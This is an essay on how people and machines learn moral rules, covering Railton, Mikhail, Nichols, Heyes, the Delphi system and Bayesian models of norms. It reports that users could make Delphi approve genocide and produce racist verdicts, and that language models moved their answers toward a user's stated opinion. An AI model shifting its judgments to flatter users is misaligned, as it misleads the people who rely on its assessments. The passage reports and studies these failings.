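P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose that the bias b, which applies to every act, is 1, the weight on harm is −3 and the weight on consent is 2.5. Surgery involves both harm and consent, so z is 0.5 and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.62 of being acceptable. Stabbing a stranger involves only harm, so z is −2 and the probability is 0.12. Whistling involves neither, so z is 1 and the probability is 0.73.

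A teacher now tells the classifier that surgery is acceptable. The target t is 1, and each weight changes by

Δw = η × (t − P) × x

where x is the weight's input (always 1 for the bias) and η, the learning rate, is 0.5. All three numbers rise by 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.189, to 1.189, −2.811 and 2.689. The probability for surgery goes up to 0.74, as the teacher intended. But stabbing also rises, from 0.12 to 0.16, and whistling from 0.73 to 0.77, because these acts share weights with surgery. Every lesson touches other cases.

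If the teacher then says that stabbing is unacceptable, the probability the classifier assigns to stabbing being acceptable falls to 0.14, and the probability for surgery also falls, to 0.71. When the two lessons alternate many times, the weight on consent keeps growing, since only consent distinguishes the two cases, and the classifier gets both right without being told that consent matters. However, if it trains only on these two cases for several hundred rounds, it will also give whistling slightly less than an even chance of being acceptable, because none of its lessons involved a harmless act.

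Mia learned the nursery's rule about paint differently. One scolding for standing by made her abandon the act-based rule completely, whereas it would have shifted a network's weights only a little. Mistaken lessons therefore do a network little harm, but it often needs many examples to learn.

The small classifier can only add up features that somebody has chosen for it, but a network with hidden layers can construct new ones, such as a combination of harm and consent that counts differently from harm and consent separately. The network is trained on the same principle as the classifier. Backpropagation works out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error, so that the weight can be adjusted to reduce the error.

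### Intuition as the output of a model

The "hidden layers" that Railton says guide people's choices belong to many-layered models of this general kind. The models continually generate expectations and adjust when those expectations are wrong. An intuition is a conscious summary of what the models have computed, so a plan can "look" shaky, or an act "feel" wrong, to someone who can't say why. Similarly, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is odd without being able to explain it.

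Railton thinks intuitions come from structured models rather than fixed reactions to a stimulus. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show, for example, that the brain tracks the size of a reward separately from the risk of not getting it, and combines the two when the animal chooses. The models can also simulate possible actions. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the cells that map the maze become active again in sequences that trace routes through it, including shortcuts the rat has never taken. When the rat approaches a fork, the cells briefly trace each path ahead. Railton suggests that people simulate social situations in a similar way, imagining how an act would feel, how it would look to others and how they would defend it afterwards, within moments and mostly without noticing.

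A learner with such a model could reach moral judgments that nobody taught her. Railton's example is a group of children who, from about the age of six, refuse to eat meat although their families eat it. They mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. In *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview, he adds that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes, other minds and what might have happened instead.

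Experiments on rats and monkeys support this account's claims about mapping and reward, but the extension from navigating mazes to making moral judgments rests largely on analogy, and Railton says he is speculating about what people simulate in moral cases. He also relies on the artificial networks of the time, which had learned to play video games and Go, as an early indication of what general learning methods could achieve.

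### Railton's classroom polls

Fiery Cushman has a simpler explanation of the trolley verdicts. In model-free learning, an animal stores a value for each act, based on past rewards, and doesn't look ahead to the consequences. In model-based learning, it predicts the consequences and evaluates those. A man going to replace a burned-out bulb may still flip the light switch because of the act's stored value, although he knows the light won't come on. Cushman suggests that pushing people has acquired a strongly negative stored value in the same way, and that this value makes the footbridge case feel wrong whatever the push would achieve. On this account, flipping a railway switch lacks such a value for most people because few have had bad experiences with it.

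Railton finds this promising but thinks it can't explain why the feeling lasts. The man would stop flipping the switch after a few weeks without a bulb, but philosophers who have thought about trolleys for years still find the push worse. Railton therefore invented cases that separate physical force from the verdict and asked students in his introductory ethics classes to vote on them anonymously.

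In Beckon, the only way to save the five is to wave a large man forward from across the track, so that he unknowingly steps in front of the trolley. In Wave, a gesture tells the five to jump clear, but another man also sees it and steps onto the track. In Bus, a suicide bomber is running toward a crowded bus as the doors close, and a passenger can push a large man, who is getting off, into the bomber, which kills the man but saves five people on board. Railton also asked whether the students would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same for having done each of these things.

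| Case | Should do it | Trust more | Trust the same | Trust less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 39% | 20% |

An aversion to physical force doesn't fit these results. Most students approved of the violent push in Bus, and most rejected a harmless-looking gesture in Beckon but approved of almost the same gesture in Wave. Their verdicts do follow how much they would trust a friend who acted that way. Distrust can't simply be a reaction to an act they thought wrong, because about two fifths of the students said one should push or beckon, yet none would trust a friend more for doing it.

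Railton concludes that the students were using a model of what kind of person would act this way. Someone who can throw a man off a bridge, or lure him to his death, probably lacks the reluctance that most people feel. Railton cites several studies in which people who were more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy, and one in which drinkers with more alcohol in their blood approved of pushing more often.

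He tested the idea further with self-driving cars, which have no driver whose character people could judge. Eighty-two percent of students wanted a car to swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill another pedestrian, but only 38 percent did if it would kill the rider. About two thirds had pictured themselves inside the car. After they saw that result, support for sacrificing the rider rose to 57 percent, and a week later it was 63 percent. The gap between the pedestrian and rider cases shrank quickly once people changed their point of view, whereas the gap between the switch and footbridge cases has persisted through decades of discussion.

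Only about 30 to 45 students answered each question in Railton's polls, they saw how their classmates had voted, and the cases differ in many ways at once. Railton says that the polls are no substitute for controlled experiments. His students were also unusually willing to use a man as a means. Ninety percent approved of turning the trolley onto the loop, while 56 percent of Hauser and colleagues' participants permitted Ned to do so. The students' resistance to pushing wasn't entirely stable either, since 56 percent of one class favored it by the end of term. The polls also don't show whether distrust leads to the verdict or both come from something else.

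Even if Railton is right about the students, his explanation fits a Bayesian account equally well. Kleiman-Weiner's models also work backwards from an act to the motives behind it when they infer whether Hank wanted somebody dead. The polls count against a stored aversion to pushing, but they can't show whether the model of character consists of learned weights or of explicit hypotheses and probabilities.

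### The Delphi experiment

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from 1.7 million verdicts, compared with 59 for Guarini's network. Later language models have long since surpassed the one it was built on, but Delphi remains an unusually direct test of how far a network can get by learning from examples of moral judgment. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives a full account of it. Sydney Levine, who helped develop the models of universalization and bargaining, is a co-author.

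The researchers built Delphi from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. They started with a version that had been trained further on common-sense questions, because someone who doesn't know that sockets are dangerous can't judge whether to let a child poke a coin into one. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combined existing collections of judgments about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers, mostly white, educated Americans, made the judgments. Delphi answered in short phrases such as "it's rude".

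On situations it had not seen in training, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time. It also responded to small changes that matter morally. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added details to a simple act. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and when the researchers also counted the size of the change, it agreed with people 74.5 percent of the time.

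Visitors to the public website soon found much worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and labelled it wasteful only at $15 billion. People could also get it to produce racist and sexist verdicts and answers approving of genocide. The institute added a disclaimer within days. Other answers were merely odd. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers admitted Delphi had difficulty judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

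Jiang and colleagues measured bias in Delphi by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the 8,094 sentences, and about 6 percent of those that named an economic group, such as the poor or the homeless. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original errors may have reflected how the world is, or how people write about it, more than a judgment about who deserves rights. Delphi also made some errors about other cultures, such as labeling eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

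### What the critics said, and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi said it was bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment. A phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out most of what a person would want to know before judging a real act.

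Their main objection is that Delphi turned a description of opinions into a prescription. A survey can report that most people in a country distrust the Roma. A machine trained on those people's opinions may pass their prejudice on as a moral verdict when it answers "it's wrong" or "it's okay." Averaging a crowd's guesses works well for the weight of an ox, which has a definite value, but Talat and colleagues think ethics is different, since societies work out their moral views through argument, and critics of slavery were once a minority. They add that nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. The workers who supplied the verdicts no longer have any say in how the machine combines them. Railton, who is much more optimistic about moral learning, argued similarly in the 2020 interview that ethical AI can't be based on sampling opinions, because the average opinion has changed greatly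 in 200 years.

Jiang and colleagues reply to such criticism in the 2025 paper. They say that Delphi predicts its participants' judgments without the team necessarily endorsing them, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend learning from examples partly because it leaves less room for researchers to impose their own values. They compare this approach to a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher would collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must also be able to correct those judgments, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi needs such correction.

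They tried two ways of providing it. First, they collected 200,000 new answers to questions from the website, many about race, gender and other identities, and retrained Delphi with these included. Errors on the human rights sentences fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Second, they built a hybrid system that breaks an act such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, rewords it, and gets Delphi's verdict on each part and rewording. The system adds verdicts from ten written rules such as "do not kill", then selects the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7 percent better than Delphi on deliberately provocative questions and 2 percent worse on ordinary ones.

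The reply is a persuasive defense of Delphi as a research tool, since predicting people's judgments is a legitimate aim in psychology. It is a less persuasive defense of a public website that answered anyone's moral questions, because a disclaimer doesn't change what "it's wrong" means. The hybrid also gives some support to the view that examples aren't enough, since written principles caught mistakes that training on 1.7 million judgments had not prevented. But further examples also reduced errors, so the failures may have been partly due to gaps in the data.

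### Distinctions nobody wrote down

Delphi must have learned most of its morality before it was trained on the Norm Bank. With only 0.1 percent of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9 percent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no special moral training, scored 60.2 percent without examples and 82.8 percent with 30 examples in its instructions, which left its weights unchanged. GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. A few examples can show a model what sort of answer people want, but they can't teach it about subjects as varied as promises, privacy and bears, so it must have learned most of that from ordinary text.

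A language model first learns to predict the next word. If it gives the actual next word a probability p, its error is −log p, which falls from 1.39 to 0.69 as p rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error over an enormous amount of text. In the sentence "When Priya discovered that her brother had read her diary, she was", the next word is more likely to be "furious" than "grateful". If her brother had instead found her lost diary and returned it unopened, "grateful" would be more likely. A network that treats the two acts differently will predict better, although nobody has labeled either act right or wrong. Novels, court reports and advice columns contain many such sentences, and often the likely next word depends on whether someone acted deliberately or by accident. Talat and colleagues cite research from 2019 onward that looks for moral distinctions in language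 models' internal representations of sentences.

Text also records what bigots and swindlers say, and a good predictor has to be able to continue their sentences too. Post-training makes some of these possible continuations more likely than others. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

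P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73 percent. Further training then changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose a man has forgotten the password to his own email and asks a language model for help, and the people comparing its answers prefer one that helps over one that refuses. When he asks for help getting into his wife's email, they prefer the refusal. Developers often give these people written guidelines, but no guideline could list every case. The model may learn to distinguish a person's own secrets from somebody else's, and apply that distinction to phones, diaries and medical records that none of the comparisons mentioned. Or it may just become less helpful whenever a man mentions his wife. Both patterns fit the two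 comparisons, and they lead to different answers only in other cases, such as when the wife is sitting beside him and has asked him to help her log in.

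## How much moral structure must be built in

A learner who infers a general rule about other people's secrets from two comparisons about email passwords is relying on something the examples don't contain. Mikhail thinks people rely on innate moral principles, while Nichols thinks they rely on general habits of statistical reasoning. A neural network starts with neither, but it learns from far more examples than any child does.

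### Mikhail's analysis of the footbridge

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review of Mikhail's 2011 book, reports his view that a person's moral knowledge includes a moral grammar, an elaborate and mostly unconscious set of rules and concepts that the mind uses to represent a case. Mikhail thinks each person's moral grammar develops from an innate universal one, as knowledge of English or Japanese develops from an innate universal grammar in Chomsky's theory. He leaves open how much moral grammars differ between societies.

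A listener works out from a string of sounds which noun goes with which verb before she can tell whether the sentence is grammatical. Mikhail thinks that someone who hears the footbridge story does something similar. She has to infer which events are means and whether there was battery, the legal term for harmful contact without consent, because the story doesn't say. She puts the events in order, works out what causes what, notices that the man never agreed to any of it, and, unless there is evidence of malice, assumes that the agent is aiming at the good result.

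Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, draws the outcome as an act tree, a chart that runs from the agent's first movement up to his goal, with side effects branching off. The trees for the two cases contain these parts:

| | Footbridge | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Touching the man (battery), throwing him (battery), making the train hit him (battery) | Throwing the switch, turning the train |
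| End | Keeping the train from killing the five | Keeping the train from killing the five |
| Side effects | The man's death (homicide) | Making the train hit the man (battery), his death (homicide) |

The order of events largely determines which harms count as means. In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it reaches the man on the side track, so hitting him can't be how the agent saves them. In the footbridge case, the train hits the man before the five are safe. His death is a side effect in both trees, so a rule against killing as a means would not separate the cases. The ban on intentional battery does separate them, because the footbridge tree has three batteries among its means and the switch tree has none.

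The tree also suggests why people judge the push more harshly than Ned's use of the loop, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' deletion test couldn't explain. Ned commits only one battery as a means, when the train hits the man. But Railton's classroom polls make this explanation doubtful. Beckoning a man onto the track also involves only one battery, since nobody touches or throws him. Yet the students favored beckoning about as rarely as the push, while a large majority favored the loop. A strict ban on battery as a means would also forbid what Ned did, which most of Hauser and colleagues' participants judged permissible.

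Still, the analysis explains the basic contrast simply, and people seem to carry it out without knowing it. One participant in an early experiment wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario." Mikhail finds the same division into end, means and side effects in legal reasoning about war, torture, negligence, hearsay and the taxation of charitable gifts. If adults everywhere use a structure they can't describe, and so can't teach directly, the idea that children already have it is attractive.

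However, the argument supports the existence of a moral grammar much more strongly than it supports the claim that the grammar is innate. People can judge endlessly many new cases, so they must have some system for breaking a case into parts and applying principles to the parts, but they could have learned that system. Only the poverty of the stimulus supports the further claim that it is innate. *Universal moral grammar* cautiously describes the grammar as "possibly" specific to morality and says that the evidence as a whole gives the innate faculty "at least modest support".

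### Where the candidate rules come from

Before seeing any evidence, any learner has to rule out most of the rules that could fit it. Suppose a child sorts acts by five yes-or-no questions: whether somebody got hurt, whether the agent caused it, whether he meant to, whether the victim had agreed, and whether the victim belongs to the child's own group. The answers define 2^5 = 32 kinds of act. A rule either forbids or allows each kind, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If the child considers them all equally likely, she can't learn anything about a kind of act she hasn't come across. Even when she knows the verdict on 31 of the 32 kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the last one.

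Now suppose she considers only rules with a simple description, such as "no hurting people on purpose unless they agreed to it". For each of the five questions, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, which leaves 3^5 = 243 rules. A few well-chosen examples can eliminate nearly all of them.

The preference for simple descriptions is a powerful restriction, but it isn't specific to morality and would be just as useful to someone learning a card game. The five questions are harder to explain. A child who couldn't ask whether somebody meant to do harm could never consider a rule about intent, whatever examples she heard.

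Mikhail's main objection to Nichols's *Rational Rules* is that it leaves out much of what a theory of moral learning should explain. In statistical learning, the learner chooses among hypotheses it can already formulate, and Nichols takes for granted the hypothesis space, the statistical methods, and the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong. In his review, Mikhail still considered the book the most creative reply to moral nativism in decades, and he welcomed Nichols's admission that children's rules are surprisingly rich given the evidence they learn from.

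Nichols concedes that he doesn't explain where these concepts come from, but replies that he never set out to. He offers a theory of "a key part of moral acquisition", and calls it empiricist because the same learning procedures work in every domain. This is a reasonable use of the word. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, defines nativism relative to a particular body of concepts or knowledge, which the nativist thinks is part of a person's initial state or develops from it without needing input from the environment. Somebody can therefore be a nativist about causes and an empiricist about promises. A child needs the concepts of agent, cause and intention just to understand why her father is opening a drawer, so being born with them wouldn't give her a moral faculty.

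"Wrong" is the exception on Mikhail's list. A child could perhaps start with a cruder idea, such as "what makes adults angry", and refine it. But she would have to discover that some acts are wrong even if no adult minds them, and that adults sometimes get angry when nobody has done anything wrong. The size principle, which favors the narrowest rule that fits the examples, doesn't explain how she would discover this.

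Mikhail has two further doubts. One is that Nichols shows how children *might* get from having no rules to having some, when the question is how they do. Nativists usually claim that learning the rules is improbable given the facts of child development, not that it is logically impossible. The point is fair, but nativists need evidence too, because nobody can say how improbable the learning is without knowing what children hear and how much a good learner could learn from it.

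The other doubt is that the rules Nichols tries to explain are too simple. Ordinary people know more than "don't steal" and "don't hit". They excuse a man who takes somebody else's umbrella thinking it is his own, and they judge a shove differently if the man was defending himself or had been threatened or provoked. Negligence and the duty to rescue are more complicated still, because applying them requires comparing what the agent did with what he could have done instead. Mikhail finds nothing in the book or its experiments that explains how a child could infer such principles from examples.

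The experiments mostly concern one distinction at a time, in rules that can be stated in a sentence. Nichols could reply that a learner who has the concept of an alternative can build rules from it as she does from her other concepts. But adding this concept makes the space of candidate rules much larger, and he would need to show that a child's examples are enough to find the right rule. Mikhail's position is also incomplete. Legal systems differ over what counts as provocation and when a stranger must attempt a rescue, so people have to learn at least some of the detail, and a nativist needs to explain how.

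### Learning from people and learning about them

Heyes thinks psychologists have been too quick to attribute to nature whatever they can't easily explain. The clearest example, in her view, is their habit of treating anything that appears early in life as innate. One-year-olds help strangers, and three-year-olds share the rewards of a joint task equally, but children of those ages have already had a year or more to learn, and infants learn very quickly.

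Her main example is the best-known experiment on infant morality, which *Nature* published in 2007. Infants aged six to ten months watched a red circle with googly eyes try to climb a slope. In some scenes, a yellow triangle came up behind it and they moved to the top together. In others, a blue square met it and they moved to the bottom. The infants then tended to reach for the triangle, apparently preferring a helper to a hinderer. Five years passed before other researchers pointed out that the triangle appeared with cheerful bouncing at the top, and the square with a collision at the bottom. The infants might simply have liked the bouncing. This delay and the low rate of successful replications suggest that psychologists had accepted a striking result without checking it carefully.

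Heyes makes a similar case about emotional contagion, the tendency to feel the distress one sees in others, which many regard as an inborn basis for sympathy. Newborns cry when they hear crying, but they cry more at a recording of themselves than at one of another newborn. A learned association between the sound of their own crying and feeling bad explains this better than concern for others does. Adults can reverse such reactions quickly. After 16 trials of smiling while seeing somebody grimace, or grimacing while seeing somebody smile, people began to smile at grimaces.

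These examples show that learning could explain evidence that nativists rely on, but not that it does. Heyes chose them because they were prominent, and she acknowledges that this leaves her open to a charge of cherry-picking.

She also thinks that researchers conflate two ways of learning. Children who learn to recognize faces learn *about* other people. They need to see many faces, but it doesn't matter whether the people they see can recognize faces themselves. Children who learn to read aloud have to learn *from* other people, because the person they listen to must be able to read the page. Something that person knows has to pass to the child. A look of disgust can be enough to pass on a norm, if the adult is reacting to a breach of it.

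On this distinction, Nadia learns about Tom when she infers how much he values strangers, and she learns from her mother when she takes on her mother's values. Heyes and Mikhail differ in large part over what learning from people can achieve. In West Africa, children learn from adults how to make bitter manioc safe to eat by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it. A child trying to discover the method alone would almost certainly die of cyanide poisoning first. Earlier generations found the method, and each generation since has learned it without having to rediscover it.

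The distinction between means and side effects could have a similar history. Communities that drew it might have fared better, and adults might pass it on through their reactions without being able to state it. People would then have a lawlike moral grammar that was neither encoded in their genes nor discovered by any one child. But the analogy with manioc is not enough to support this idea. If the distinction is an invention, many societies must have either inherited it from a common source or invented it independently, since Awad and colleagues found the same order of verdicts in all 42 countries they studied.

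### What a network starts with

Before training, a neural network's weights are typically random numbers that encode no concept of intention or wrongness. The network's architecture and training procedure make some patterns easier to learn than others, but none of these biases is about morality. So if a network learns to treat means and side effects differently, at least some learners can make that distinction without innate moral principles.

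The difficulty is that the network is trained on far more language than a child hears. Meta trained its Llama 3.2 models, which are small by current standards, on up to nine trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly seven trillion words. That is about 70,000 times the 100 million words a child has heard by her tenth birthday if she hears ten million a year, a generous estimate.

The text is also unlike what a child hears. It includes criminal judgments, advice columns and lectures on the trolley problem itself. And the people who wrote it already had moral concepts, so in Heyes's terms the network learns from them. It can't show how those concepts first arose, any more than a child who learns to read can show how people invented writing. (A child has some advantages too. She sees her brother cry when she hits him, and he hits her back.)

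Language models therefore provide evidence against the claim that general learning could never produce moral distinctions, but little evidence about Mikhail's narrower claim that a child's experience is too limited to produce them.

### Putting a prior into a network

A network can acquire a Bayesian learner's expectations through training, so the Bayesian learner with 243 candidate rules and the network with random weights are less different than they seem. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths showed this for language in 2025. They started with a Bayesian model whose prior favored certain kinds of simple pattern in strings of symbols. They drew many artificial languages from that prior and trained a network on them one after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it would learn the next one faster. Afterwards the network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, much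 as the Bayesian model did. It could also learn from millions of words of ordinary English, which was more data than the Bayesian model could have handled.

The network's prior is in its starting weights, and nothing in the finished network looks like a list of hypotheses with probabilities. This matters for the dispute about innateness because moral structure could be built in without any rule being written down. Evolution could have given children a brain that learns some kinds of moral rule more easily than others, and a theorist who looked inside it for Mikhail's principles might not find them. Mikhail quotes a relevant warning from Marr that we shouldn't use facts about the brain to infer which procedures it uses before we know what problem it has to solve.

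A network might also come to act like a Bayesian learner without anyone intending it. A language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Sang Michael Xie and others proposed in 2021 that this is a form of implicit Bayesian inference. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what sort of document it is, and a set of examples gives it the same kind of clue. The prediction is then an average over the possibilities:

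P(answer | examples) = [sum of P(answer | c, examples) × P(c | examples) over every possible source c]

Suppose a model's instructions contain two verdicts from an unfamiliar school, each punishing a child for an accident. Suppose also that nine schools in ten are ordinary and punish one accident in 20, while the rest are strict and punish four in five. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 against the school being strict. Each verdict is 16 times as likely to come from a strict school as from an ordinary one, so after two verdicts the odds are about 28 to 1 that the school is strict, and the probability that it will punish the next accident is about 77 percent. A model that predicted well would have to give roughly that probability, however it computed it.

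This changes the earlier contrast between Mia, who dropped a rule after one scolding, and a network, whose weights barely move after one lesson. A trained language model can also change its answers sharply after one example, because slow changes to its weights during training have taught it how to use examples. In that case, the two accounts describe the same learner at different levels. They still compete when a Bayesian theorist claims that people have particular hypotheses in mind, such as an act-based rule and an outcome-based one, but a network's answers show no sign of that division.

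Xie and others worked mainly with artificial data in which each document had a definite hidden source. Real text is messier, and how closely language models follow Bayes' rule outside such settings is an open question.

### Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an act would be acceptable in a given country, and whether an act was moral. For the moral questions, the models read a short story that gave the situation, a relevant norm and the person's intentions, followed by a new fact that should make the act look better or worse.

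The researchers asked each model for several probabilities separately, including the prior probability that the act was moral, the probability of the new fact if the act was moral and if it wasn't, and the posterior. They could then check whether the posterior followed from the model's other answers. Suppose a model gives the act a prior of 0.6, and gives the new fact a probability of 0.5 if the act is moral and 0.1 if it isn't. The posterior should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.04), or about 0.88. If the model gives 0.7, it is off by about 0.18.

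OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did best, with a typical error of 0.197. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 0.269, the smallest Llama model 0.307, and Mistral 7B 0.454. If the correct posteriors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.289. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then be only slightly more consistent than that program, and the Llama and Mistral models would be less consistent.

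The models were also swayed by the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues compared a question with no opinion attached, the same question with a third person's opinion, and the same question with the user's own. Another person's opinion can be evidence, so some movement toward it is reasonable, but every model moved further when the opinion was the user's. Compared with no opinion, the average effect of the user's opinion was large enough to move a probability of 50 percent to 76 percent for the smallest Llama model and to 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. This sometimes brought a model closer to the correct posterior, but only because it had moved too little in response to the evidence.

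When Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on 600 of its own most consistent answers, its errors fell significantly. They also cite work by Linlu Qiu and others, who found that language models depart from Bayes' rule more than people do, and that training them on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian model improved their reasoning on other tasks.

These results are evidence against the idea that language models are good Bayesian reasoners in general, though all the models tested were small or inexpensive, and much stronger models have appeared since. The main figures also combine the three tasks, so the models may have done better or worse on morality than on the rest. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that implicit inference underlies the models' verdicts, because Atwell and colleagues test only the probabilities a model states and make no claim about what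 happens inside it. People who are asked for probabilities also neglect priors and revise their views too cautiously, and a toddler who learns a word from three examples couldn't state a probability at all.

Consistency is also a much weaker standard than moral competence. A model that began almost certain that slavery was acceptable could update that belief correctly and still be wrong after seeing a lot of evidence.

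### A test with a child's experience

May suggests that if artificial systems don't learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, this might be evidence against Nichols. If they do learn them, that could count against Mikhail. To test this, researchers would need recordings of what children see and hear in their first six years or so, which would contain at most about 60 million words. They could train three networks on these recordings. The first would start with random weights. The second would start with a preference for simple rules, acquired by the method McCoy and Griffiths used for language. The third would receive every event already divided into end, means and side effects, as in Mikhail's trees. All three would then judge what Ned and Oscar do, in stories a six-year-old could follow.

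If the network with random weights told the two men apart, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus would be much weaker. If only the network with the trees did, nativists would have much better evidence than they have now. If the network with the preference for simple rules succeeded, that would support Nichols, provided that the preference came from practice on patterns unrelated to morality.

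Failure would be harder to interpret, because networks need more examples than people do to learn almost everything, including things nobody thinks are innate. The researchers would therefore need a comparison, such as the rules of a playground game that are as complicated as the moral distinction and come up about as often in the recordings. If the network learned the rules but not the distinction, that would suggest there is something special about morality.

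Even if a network succeeded, Mikhail's question of how children learn would remain, and the network's mistakes might be more useful for answering it than its final score. The youngest children in Partington and colleagues' experiment tended to apply a rule to everyone, and most of those in Stegall and colleagues' study treated a duty to visit two barns as a ban on visiting a third. A network that made these mistakes partway through training and later stopped making them would resemble a child much more closely than one that only ended up with the right answers.

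## Whether people learn and judge as the Bayesian models predict

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a person's beliefs. Psychologists have compared its predictions with people's answers about norms, punishment and character, and have often found a close match. It is harder to tell whether people reached those answers by anything like Bayesian inference, because simpler learning models sometimes give the same answers.

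### Inferring a norm from what strangers do

A traveler in a foreign canteen thinks there is a 50 percent chance that diners have to return their trays. She assumes that 80 percent of diners return their trays where such a norm exists, and 30 percent where it doesn't. When a man walks out and leaves his tray on the table, her probability that the norm exists falls to 22 percent. Then a stranger calls him back to return it. If she thinks a stranger is ten times as likely to do this where the norm exists, her probability rises to 74 percent.

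In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this. They gave 200 American adults two stories, one about a tray and one about litter. One group estimated how likely the norm was to exist, and how likely the characters were to act in various ways with and without it. A second group estimated how likely the norm was to exist after one character broke it and another did or didn't object. Tan and Ong could calculate the answers the second group should give from the first group's estimates, so they didn't have to choose any priors themselves. As predicted, belief in the norm fell after the violation and recovered after an objection.

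They also compared three theories of how people think norms work. In the first, a norm changes what people want and also directly influences how they act. In the second, it influences how they act but not what they want, and in the third, it influences how they act only by changing what they want. Across both stories, the models' predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. These figures are too similar to decide between the theories, especially because each correlation is based on only a few averages. The first theory did worst of the three in the tray story, although participants' other answers contradicted both its rivals. A model with wants but no norms did equally well in that story but fell well behind in the litter story.

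Many of Tan and Ong's participants were already sure that the norms existed, which left them little to learn. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, published in March 2026, examined how much evidence people need to infer a norm. One person following a norm raised observers' belief in it above 50 percent, as long as nobody broke it. When some group members broke it, belief still rose with the share who complied. Someone who just went along with the majority would show much the same pattern.

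*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) found that by middle childhood, children can also tell from a brief look at a new place how helpful or antisocial people are there. They expect the same of behavior they haven't seen, and they adjust their own choices in a game that sets personal gain against the common good, but only in that place. A hierarchical Bayesian model predicts all of this. The paper treats the results as support for evolved mechanisms for acquiring norms. The two explanations are compatible, since natural selection could have produced a mechanism that approximates Bayesian inference.

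Many developmental psychologists think that children automatically tie norms to groups. When children aged three to twelve hear that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most say it is not okay for a Glerk to eat a red one. Partington and colleagues reply that such answers may be reasonable given what the children have heard. In their own experiment, even the five- and six-year-olds showed some sensitivity to the evidence when they put the rule in their own words, so their answers to the yes-or-no questions may not have shown all they had learned. Partington and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Riggs, in which children aged three to seven made sensible inferences about whether a country-wide norm held in one of the country's cities.

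### What people learn from punishment

When a teacher punishes a pupil, the class learns something about the act and something about the teacher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, modeled both inferences together. Observers assume that an authority chooses the response with the highest utility:

U = α_self × U_self + α_target × U_target + α_justice × U_justice

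U_self is the authority's own gain or loss from the response, U_target is the harm to the person punished, and U_justice is how well the severity fits the wrongness of the act. The three α's are the authority's motives: selfishness, bias for or against the target, and concern for justice. An observer sees only the response and jointly infers the motives and the wrongness of the act.

An example shows why the inferences depend on each other. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that an unfamiliar act is wrong. She expects the culprit's friend to punish it 60 percent of the time if it is wrong and 5 percent if it isn't. If the friend punishes it, the probability that it is wrong rises to 92 percent. If she expects a rival to punish it 90 percent of the time if it is wrong and 60 percent if it isn't, the rival's punishment raises the probability only to 60 percent.

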